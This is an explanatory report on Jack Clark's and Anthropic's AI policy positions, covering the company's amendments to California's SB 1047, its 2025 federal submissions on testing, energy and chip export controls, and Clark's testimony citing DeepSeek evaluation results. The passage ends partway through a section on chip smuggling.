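# Anthropic's policy advocacy under Jack Clark: SB 1047, export controls and federal submissions

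## What was Jack Clark's role in Anthropic's policy positions?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and led its public policy work from the company's early days until 11 March 2026. He ran the team behind Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 (a California AI safety bill), exports of advanced chips, the White House's AI Action Plan and transparency rules for the largest AI developers. But other people signed several of the most important documents, and some carried no individual's name, so it takes some care to separate Clark's arguments from the company's.

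### Career and the March 2026 handover

In *About*, the biography on his website, Clark says he was a technical journalist who covered AI research and computing for The Register, Bloomberg BusinessWeek and other outlets. He then became policy director of OpenAI. He was a founding member of the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks the field's progress, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. He also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that is the best record of his views when he is not speaking for his employer. It has more than 100,000 weekly readers, according to AI for Good's 2026 biography, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*.

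Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that Clark had been head of public policy for more than five years. Anthropic was about five years old by then, so he had held the job for nearly all of the company's existence.

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group on AI's effects on society, and appointed Clark to lead it as Head of Public Benefit. Three research teams moved under him: one that stress-tests models, one that studies how people use them and one that tracks their effect on jobs and the economy. Sarah Heck, until then head of external affairs, took over Public Policy. She had earlier worked at the payments firm Stripe and at the White House National Security Council. She reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026). A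 company spokesperson told Axios that Anthropic would continue to advocate for export controls, a federal framework, model transparency and protections for electricity customers, which suggests that its policy agenda did not change under Heck.

The handover came days after Anthropic sued the US government for designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that would stop the company's clients from using its technology in their Pentagon work. Clark told Field that he had been considering such a move since November and that the main reason for it was the pace of AI progress. He said that in 2025 he had given more attention to policy matters such as SB 53, a second California bill, than to AI research and development. There is little other direct evidence of which bills he personally focused on. Clark still argues about AI risk in public, as in an NPR interview by Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026),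 *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, but Heck is now responsible for the company's policy documents.

### Who spoke for the company

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) noted that the Public Policy team drafts the suggestions Anthropic sends to lawmakers. Clark headed that team, so he very likely agreed to its major positions, but the public record seldom gives more detail about his role. The company told Field that the team tripled in size in 2025, which makes it riskier to assume that Clark wrote any given sentence.

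Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the company's letter to the California Assembly about SB 1047 on 23 July 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, signed its letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). Clark's name does not appear in either letter. Anthropic made its 2025 submissions to the federal government in its own name, and Clark treated them as the company's. In *Import AI 410*, he cited an estimate of future electricity needs as something "Anthropic said" in its White House submission, not as his own forecast.

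Clark testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In his written statement (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*), he used "I" for his belief that powerful AI could be built by late 2026 or early 2027 and for his reasons for becoming an American citizen, but "we" for the recommendations. He spoke more for the company in his written answers to the committee's follow-up questions (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). When asked what norms should govern military AI, for example, he began with what "Anthropic is committed to". Because he testified under his job title, he was speaking for Anthropic, so the recommendations are both his and the company's. He also made the case to reporters, telling Semafor before the hearing that America had "a whole pile of other work" to do besides winning the race (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*,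 2025).

Others also testified for Anthropic. Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023, and Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, did so on 2 December 2025 (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

The testimony, written answers, interviews and newsletter can therefore count as Clark's. The SB 1047 letters, federal submissions, transparency proposals and endorsements of bills are Anthropic's, and Clark is responsible for these as a department head, not as their author.

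### Terms a reader will need

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable and costly AI models. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, so legislators who want to regulate only these companies set a *threshold* using figures that a developer can calculate beforehand. SB 1047 initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A university laboratory or a small start-up falls far below that threshold. Other laws base the threshold on a company's annual revenue.

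A *safety framework* is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic told the Assembly that under a typical framework, the developer tests each new generation of models for the capability to cause catastrophic harm and adopts stronger safety and security measures when the results cross a set threshold. For example, if tests showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the plan might require the developer to filter certain requests and better protect the model from theft before releasing it. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish one. The term in SB 1047 was "safety and security protocol".

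These plans began as voluntary documents, which a company can write and change as it likes. Much of the argument in California and Washington was about how far the law should go beyond that. A legislature could require only that a company have a plan and tell the truth about it. It could also let officials judge whether the plan is good enough, or leave the plan's contents to the company and hold it liable if a bad plan contributes to a disaster.

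Anthropic's positions also concerned whether states or the federal government should regulate AI. States may regulate a subject that Congress has left open, but federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating the subject at all. This is called *federal preemption*. Without a general federal statute on frontier AI safety, California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, could write rules that mattered well beyond its borders. Amodei conceded to Newsom that national security risks might be best handled federally, but Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. When it endorsed SB 53 a year later, Anthropic (2025) again preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but again did not want to wait for one.

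As a congressional witness, Clark also called for a federal framework and warned that without one, an accident or misuse would lead to "really extreme overregulation", as quoted in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race with China*. This argument for early, moderate rules can appeal to people who dislike regulation. It does not support preempting state laws without replacing them, since that would create the regulatory gap Clark was worried about.

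A *comment* to a federal agency is a written submission that any person or company may file when the agency invites views. An agency that proposes a binding rule must generally consider the significant comments and explain its response. An office that is only gathering advice, as the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was when it prepared the AI Action Plan, does not have to respond. Comments have no legal force, and they are weak evidence of influence because many organisations file at once and often ask for the same things.

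### The starting point: Amodei's 2023 testimony

Anthropic's first major statement to Congress was stricter than most of what the company asked for over the next two years. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that the country should set policy for the AI of two to three years ahead, because the technology was moving too fast for anything else. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these imply growth of about sixfold to twentyfold a year.

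Amodei stressed biological risks most. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge, missing from Google and textbooks, that certain steps towards a biological attack require. They found that the models of the day could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years. In his testimony he only outlined the findings, without test scores, and offered senators a private briefing instead, so outsiders could not check the extrapolation on which his case for urgency rested.

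Amodei recommended that the government secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the trained models themselves, and require frontier developers to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He also recommended a "testing and auditing regime" for new models, with checks at regular points during training and again before release. Finally, he wanted Congress to fund the science of measurement, because testing for AI was far less developed than testing for aeroplanes or cars. He proposed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, as the overseer.

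The second recommendation built on a promise that several companies, including Anthropic, had just made to the White House to test their models. Amodei suggested that legislation could make the tests compulsory for all models and require a pass before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, and said that such a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". The three proposals depended on one another. Control of the supply chain would preserve an American lead, the lead would leave room for strict rules at home, and better measurement would make those rules meaningful.

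A year later, Anthropic argued in the debate over SB 1047 that the state should not prescribe what a safety framework contains. In June 2026, after Clark had left the policy job, Amodei again called for compulsory standards, writing that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

### What Clark thought AI policy should do

Clark expressed much less certainty in his own writing from the period. In *Import AI 377*, he explained that he was often confused or unsure in public about his policy positions, partly in reaction to people in AI policy who made overconfident statements. His fullest account is an essay in issue 375 of the newsletter. Willison (2024) linked to it in *GPT-2 five years later* on 3 June 2024, seven weeks before Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047.

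The essay looks back at GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when Clark worked there. OpenAI at first released only part of it, for fear of misuse. Clark judged that the misuses OpenAI predicted had all come about, but later than expected, with much better systems and with less effect. He suspected that holding the model back had spurred other groups to build copies. He also worked through the cost. One public estimate put GPT-2's training at about $50,000 in 2019, and Clark reckoned that the same job cost about $250 in 2024. Nobody, Clark concluded, can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. (The same arithmetic is awkward for any legal threshold fixed in dollars or computing operations, since a capability that sits above the line today may sit below it a few years later.)

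He concluded that in policy "a little goes a long way", and that advocates should push a few measures that look good in any future rather than a programme built for one forecast. He also worried that governments rarely give back power, so any authority they receive will remain or grow. For this reason he had disagreed with proposals for licences to develop AI, a worldwide pause, burdens on openly released models, and new bureaucracies that put compliance barriers in front of deployment. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent chilling effect on reactor construction as a cautionary example. He was still confident that governments should measure what AI systems can do and monitor their effects on society. He also wrote that significant regulatory action might be necessary if AI kept improving as his colleagues expected.

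Clark and Amodei agreed about measurement and NIST but differed on approval before release. A duty to pass prescribed tests before deployment works much like a licence, though Amodei did not use that word. Anthropic's July 2024 letter, which opposed a new state agency and prescriptive standards, is closer to Clark's essay than to Amodei's testimony. This may reflect Clark's influence, but the evidence is circumstantial. Dempsey's main argument was that safety science was immature, a point Amodei had already made to the Senate, and the company's leaders may have changed their minds together.

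In spring 2025 Clark described the same problem from an official's point of view. He imagined a senior policymaker, already busy with a land war and the threat of inflation, hearing from an earnest young expert that "something akin to god is coming in two years". In his account, every available response has drawbacks. Export controls hurt a very large industry and add to geopolitical tension, while a government testing body takes staff or money from other priorities. A handful of officials would negotiate voluntary commitments with companies that have more people and better information. Legislation uses up political capital, and companies will either fight it or help in a way that "tries to bend the rules" to their advantage. Clark was then head of policy at Anthropic, one of those companies, and did not exempt it from this description.

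### Main documents, 2023 to March 2026

- 25 July 2023: Amodei's written testimony to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee
- 23 July 2024: Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047, signed by Dempsey
- 21 August 2024: Anthropic's second letter on SB 1047, signed by Amodei
- March 2025: submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, in the company's name
- April 2025: position on the Diffusion Rule (the Commerce Department's rule on AI chip exports), in the company's name
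- 25 June 2025: Clark's testimony to the House Select Committee
- July 2025: proposed transparency framework for frontier developers, in the company's name
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53
- 10 September 2025: Clark's written answers to the House Select Committee
- 2 December 2025: Chhabra's testimony to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee
- 11 March 2026: Anthropic's announcement of the handover from Clark to Heck

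## What did Anthropic ask for on SB 1047, and did its changes weaken the bill?

In July 2024 Anthropic asked the California Assembly to amend SB 1047 so that developers would be liable after a catastrophe, rather than penalised for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. The Legislature adopted much of this, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The changes weakened the bill's main means of prevention, the fine for an inadequate safety plan, but the version that reached Newsom was still considerably stricter than the one Anthropic had proposed.

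### The bill before Anthropic's letter

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it. In June, a month before Anthropic wrote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how the bill worked in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and was meant to stop them from causing "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from a model committing serious crimes autonomously; and other harms of similar gravity.

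Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, add a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to name tests sufficient to show this. If an unreasonable risk remained after training, the developer could not release the model. Every year the developer had to certify its compliance to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The division would also accredit auditors, advise the Attorney General on possible violations and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold.

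The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. Courts could order a model to be shut down or deleted only after harm had occurred or if there was an imminent threat to public safety. Fines required neither, and could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The committee considered the requirements "not onerous", partly because the large developers already claimed to follow similar procedures.

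### The letter of 23 July 2024

Anthropic told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written. It promised support if legislators made all of its amendments, and said it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

Anthropic accepted that catastrophic risks were real and that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage them, but it objected to the state deciding what a good protocol contains. It cited its own experience with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which its leaders had spent months drafting. The first product launch under the policy still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic thought a state office with no experience of building frontier models could easily be wrong about which precautions work, and that detailed rules might lock the industry into poor precautions.

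Its alternative, the deterrence model, had three parts:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million must write and publish a protocol, but the state does not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state enforces only honesty and transparency.
3. If a catastrophe occurs and a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to it, the developer shares liability, even if someone else misused the model.

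Anthropic explained the third part by comparing AI developers with laptop manufacturers. It argued that no court would blame a manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer cannot prevent that use. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic said the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. It added that the approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, at their own peril.

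The detailed amendments left the state slightly more power than the summary suggests. The Attorney General could still act before any harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

Anthropic opposed prescriptive rules because nobody yet knew the best practices, but under its liability clause, courts would judge a protocol against "best practices or relevant standards". If a regulator cannot say in advance what makes a good protocol, a jury may also struggle to say so after a disaster, although it would know how the disaster happened.

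Anthropic also wanted to remove a rule requiring cloud providers to check the identity and purpose of customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, saying it duplicated federal requirements. That is a good reason only if the federal requirements last, since a state law would stay in force if federal policy changed. Anthropic feared that broad whistleblower protection would lead to leaks of intellectual property, and that the rules for contractors would cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. It asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, arguing that the shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

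### What the Legislature adopted

The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked the "bulk" of these proposals but was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments. The table compares Anthropic's requests with *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, and with the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

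| Anthropic's request | What the amendments adopted | What they left |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Fines only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk | Court orders (injunctions) to enforce any part of the bill before harm |
| Leave the protocol's contents to developers | "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Nine required elements, including a testing procedure and conditions for a shutdown |
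| Make the protocol's quality count when courts assess liability | Adopted, as one factor among several | – |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished | Its safety guidance, auditor rules and power over the threshold, all moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Nothing | The whole requirement |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Lighter duties for contractors | Protection for employees who report an unreasonable risk, even if no rule is broken |
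| Allow 15 days to report incidents, not 72 hours | Nothing | The short deadline |
| Drop uniform pricing of computing and models | Adopted | – |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted | – |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No explicit mention of deletion or full shutdown as remedies | Courts' general power to issue orders |
| Exempt authorised military and intelligence operations, and drop the catch-all category of harm | Nothing | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity, with no military exemption |

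Some of these changes affected the bill's reputation more than its effect. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the safety standard and the meaning of perjury among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. Replacing "assurance" with "care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, made it harder to claim that developers would have to prove their models safe.

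The auditing rules became tougher, though Anthropic had asked for none of these changes. The June version required a certificate from an outside auditor starting in 2028, while the final bill required annual independent audits starting in January 2026. The August amendments also replaced non-binding guidance for auditors with binding regulations, and let the Attorney General seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misreported.

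### One developer under three versions

Suppose a developer spends $200 million, not counting salaries, on a new model. The developer writes a protocol, publishes it and follows it, but the tests for whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon are far too weak.

Under the June bill, this developer would already have been breaking the law, because weak tests cannot give reasonable assurance. The Frontier Model Division could have alerted the Attorney General, who could have sought a penalty even though nobody had been hurt, up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for another. In practice, enforcement would have depended on whether the Division had staff who could recognise a weak test.

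Under Anthropic's version, the state could demand nothing more of the developer. Outsiders could read and criticise the protocol, but the Attorney General could act only if a catastrophe was imminent, and it isn't obvious how the Attorney General would find out that one was. There would be no Division and no compulsory audit. The new whistleblower protection would cover only reports of false statements and breaches of the protocol, so an employee who thought the protocol itself was dangerous would have to rely on existing labour law. If a terrorist used the model in an attack, the developer would share liability for it.

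The amended bill fell between the two. The Attorney General could not fine the developer until there was harm or an imminent risk, but an auditor would have to assess whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and employees could report the danger with legal protection. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order better tests or block the release. California law requires a threat of irreparable injury for such an order, a bar Calvin called "high but reachable". After an attack, the court would consider the weak protocol when deciding whether the developer had been negligent.

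### Can liability prevent a very large harm?

Critics of the deterrence model objected that a company cannot pay more than it has, which is a problem for liability in general. A firm worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of paying gives it the right incentive. If it causes $400 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 1.25%, and the victims or the public must bear the rest.

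Suppose a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by p, the disaster would do damage D, and the firm's total worth is W. If D is larger than W, the precaution is worth up to p × D to society but only p × W to a firm that cares solely about money. If better testing lowers the probability of the $400 billion disaster by one in a thousand, it is worth $400 million to society and $5 million to the firm. A larger W narrows the gap, but the damage from a bad enough catastrophe would exceed the worth of any company, and some catastrophes might leave no functioning court to sue in.

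For this reason the critics wanted penalties for creating the risk, like those nuclear operators face for unsafe practices even when nobody is hurt. The June bill had such penalties, but they were modest. A guaranteed $20 million fine has the same expected cost as a 0.4% chance of losing $5 billion, so it would deter a firm more than liability would only if the firm put its chance of such a loss below 0.4% or ignored remote risks altogether. It is quite plausible that a firm would ignore remote risks, and this is probably the better argument for acting before harm occurs.

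Liability could work better than the example implies if developers and their investors had already learned to be careful from several smaller disasters. Compulsory insurance would also help, provided that insurers could price the risk and afford to pay the claim. Anthropic did not propose insurance in its July letter. In its August letter, it mentioned regulating insurance, and private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, as possible ways to strengthen incentives, but developed neither idea. The objection is serious because the deterrence model is weakest for the disasters that Anthropic gave as the reason for having a law.

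### The August letter and the veto

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and its own suggested version, which is a fair description of the changes in the table above. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It welcomed the duty to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, and the link between the protocol's quality and liability. It still worried that ambiguous audit rules and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions could bring back enforcement before any harm had occurred.

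In its letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three. On those estimates, serious misuse could become possible before prescriptive rules made sense.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system was used in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

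Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. The company had accepted a threshold based on cost, and Newsom did not mention customer checks, whistleblowers or reporting deadlines. Nothing in his veto message suggests that he would have signed the bill if it had included the rest of Anthropic's amendments.

### The dispute over Anthropic's conduct

Consumer Watchdog, in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, said the amended bill had less "teeth". Other critics said Anthropic had removed the main way of stopping a reckless developer in time, which is true of fines. But Anthropic's July letter made three exceptions to its opposition to enforcement before harm, so those who said it opposed all such enforcement were wrong.

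Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the July proposals "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". He worried that such wide-ranging amendments would send the bill back through other committees, each of which could kill it. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety. FastDemocracy's record shows that the bill avoided those extra committees and went from the Appropriations Committee to the Assembly floor, where it passed by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, though this outcome does not settle what Anthropic intended.

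Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, noted that Anthropic's August letter never formally declared support for the bill. In Sacramento, a letter's subject line normally states the sender's position. Anthropic's July letter had "Support if amended" there, but its August letter had only the bill's number and author. The company also did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though it gave him a favourable assessment, which was more than most of the industry offered.

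Samin also alleged, without naming his sources, that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, that only internal pressure made it behave better than its rivals, and that Amazon's influence led to the request to drop customer checks. All three claims are unconfirmed. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents out computing, so it had a reason to want the checks dropped, but that is not evidence that it intervened.

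The company's defenders deny the first two allegations. They say Anthropic tried to turn a strong but unviable bill into a weaker, viable one. The votes before Anthropic's letter give little sign that the bill was unviable in the Legislature. It had passed the Senate by 32 to 1 and two Assembly committees by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The real obstacle was the governor, and the amendments did not win him over. They did not satisfy some prominent opponents either. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The defenders may still be right that the original had even less chance of becoming law.

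In *SB 1047 is Amended* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball thought Anthropic's letter was sensible and had hoped for a compromise, but he opposed the amended bill. He argued that policy should respond to known facts rather than guesses about a technology whose path is radically uncertain, and asked readers to imagine a similar law being passed when the Macintosh came out in 1984. He conceded that if AI were already as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the amended version would be among the lightest ways to deal with it. He and Anthropic therefore disagreed largely about whether the evidence justified a law. Both accepted that most existing models could not cause such harm, but Anthropic thought the trend was enough.

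Ball also thought the amendments had spoiled Anthropic's central idea. He had read the July letter as proposing that a developer's liability depend largely on how its protocol compared with its peers'. In the final bill the protocol was only one consideration, and he feared that courts would in effect hold developers liable however careful they had been. The bill required only reasonable care, so his fear was a prediction about how juries would apply it.

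Anthropic later became more critical of SB 1047. In August 2024, it told Newsom that the bill left the details of a protocol up to the companies. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort.

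## What did Anthropic ask Washington for on chips, model testing and energy?

In 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the government's AI testing body, to build 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 and to make it harder for China to get advanced chips. The administration broadly agreed about testing and energy, but it dropped a chip rule and reopened chip sales against Anthropic's wishes. By December 2026 Congress was close to imposing its own limits. Anthropic was right that smuggling was a real problem, but some of its examples were poor, and its prediction of a growing American lead has not held up well.

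### The submission of 6 March 2025

Anthropic (2025) advised the White House on its AI Action Plan under six headings: testing, export controls, security at AI companies, energy, government adoption and economic effects. The advice was urgent largely because Anthropic forecast that "powerful AI" could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It used the term for systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does and work alone on a task for days or weeks.

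On testing, Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. It also wanted NIST to develop national security tests with the defence and intelligence agencies. It wrote that testing should become compulsory for developers if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the capacity to produce such evidence. This was a weaker request than Amodei's in 2023. Anthropic did not say how much evidence would be enough. It reported that its newest model showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development, but evidently did not think this was sufficient.

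On exports, it had four main requests:

- Control the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China because it fell outside the existing limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excels at generating text, which developers now do on a large scale when they train models by trial and error.
- Require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
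- Lower the limit below which buyers in "Tier 2" countries could order chips without a licence, then 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million an order.
- Consider more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls.

The tiers came from the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other adversaries could not, and Tier 2, which covered most of the world, faced caps on purchases. Orders below the 1,700-chip limit did not count towards the caps. Thirty shell companies, each ordering just under the limit, could therefore have obtained about 50,000 chips without any official reviewing the sales. Anthropic did not propose a new limit and left the choice to a government committee.

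Anthropic treated security at AI companies as part of the same problem, because a thief who copies a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one. It asked for communication channels between the companies and the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new NIST standards. It suggested using government contracts to encourage companies to adopt stronger security, whereas Amodei had told the Senate that strict standards should be compulsory.

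Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by the same year. Seven weeks later, its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited a projection of 50 gigawatts by 2030. In June, Clark told Congress that the country needed 50 gigawatts by 2027. Neither he nor the company explained why the dates changed. The 2027 date means adding about 18 gigawatts a year, and the 2030 date about nine.

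The last two headings were less contentious. Anthropic wanted the government to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. This would also make the government a very large customer for companies like Anthropic. The company also wanted official surveys to cover how people and businesses use AI, and the White House to examine how AI might change the tax base.

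### What the AI Action Plan adopted

The White House published the Plan on 23 July 2025. In its response, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its own. It welcomed the Plan's support for CAISI's testing of frontier models and for research into how models work and how to control them. It also praised faster permits for data centres and power, but did not claim that the White House had adopted the 50-gigawatt target.

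The Plan and Anthropic's March submission seem to overlap most on government adoption of AI. In Anthropic's summary of the Plan, the Office of Management and Budget tackles "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", which matches Anthropic's request almost word for word. But this is not good evidence that the submission changed anyone's mind, because Anthropic wrote both the request and the summary, and faster adoption was an obvious goal for an administration that wanted to promote AI.

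Anthropic wanted the Plan to do more to make developers disclose their safety testing. The administration had also just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and Anthropic objected. The Plan called denying advanced computing to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security", and Anthropic asked the White House to apply that principle to the H20.

### The argument for chip controls

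Anthropic made its fullest case in the April comment, where it urged the Commerce Department to keep and strengthen the Diffusion Rule without pausing it while making changes.

First, capability depends on computing power, or "compute". Anthropic relied on scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with its size, its training data and the compute used to train it. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable systems had doubled about every six months.

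Second, compute depends on good chips. The computing power of AI chips had doubled about every two years, so a country limited to the permitted level would fall further behind with each generation. Anthropic cited an estimate that by 2027, training on older, permitted chips could cost ten times as much as training on current ones.

Third, China could not yet make enough good chips. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 910C, performed about 1.04 trillion operations a second per watt, half as many as Nvidia's GB200. That was only 14% more than Huawei's 2019 chip, while the GB200 performed 167% more per watt than Nvidia's 2020 chip. Only about 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were made without defects, and Huawei's software was also far behind.

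Computation per watt is an odd measure to stress, because China has plenty of electricity. Clark described power capacity as an area where Beijing had an advantage, according to Semafor. A country with spare power can make up for inefficient chips by using more of them, if it can manufacture enough. The figures on defects are therefore better evidence for Anthropic's case.

To show that existing controls were working, Anthropic cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs only threefold. If two groups started level and grew at these rates, the faster group would use 4.6 times as much compute after three years. The slower group would then have as much compute as the faster one had about 11 months earlier, and it would fall almost four months further behind each year.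 If compute were all that mattered, the American lead should have grown steadily.

The timing is a problem for this evidence, because Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, about a year after the slowdown began. Something else must have started the slowdown, even if the controls prolonged it. Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that Epoch's confidence varied by model and that Epoch considered one estimate speculative.

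### Clark's evidence on DeepSeek

Clark gave the House China committee results from Anthropic's own tests of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and updated in May as R1-0528. In his June testimony, Clark put both versions about six months behind the leading American models when they came out. In September, he wrote that the original R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. He had not mentioned the 18-month figure in June and did not explain how Anthropic had measured it.

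| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up when optimising another model's training | 0.4% | 8.5% | 26.25% (Sonnet 3.6), 200% (Opus 4) |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, score out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | About 50 (Sonnet 3.7), over 80 (Sonnet 4) |
| Refusals of 24 dangerous biology questions | – | 4 | 13 and 12 (two Claude 4 models) |

DeepSeek did better on some tests. R1-0528 solved three of ten difficult hacking challenges every time, and both R1 models beat the newest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weapons knowledge. Clark considered this an exception and concluded that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks. Their low refusal rate was therefore mainly a reason to worry about more capable successors.

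Claude's refusal figures were not especially good either. Representative Haley Stevens, in a written question, said that American models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, but the two Claude models had answered about half of them. Anthropic was also testing a competitor with questions that outsiders could not check. Clark argued that the tests had to stay private because developers would otherwise train their models to pass them, and that the government should therefore run its own. This is a reasonable argument for funding CAISI.

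R1 is less clear as evidence about export controls. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia H800s, which Clark thought it had probably bought before the US restricted them in October 2023, so R1 may show what a Chinese lab could do with chips bought before the controls were tightened. Clark also cited reports that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which is more direct evidence that the controls were holding DeepSeek back.

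He was less careful with a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang had said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much compute to match American results, because they used compute and data less efficiently. Clark reported this accurately in one answer, but in another he presented it as an admission that DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage", which suggests that it had a quarter as much compute.

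### Nvidia and the smuggling stories

Anthropic wrote in April that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic replied that smuggling through shell companies was well documented.

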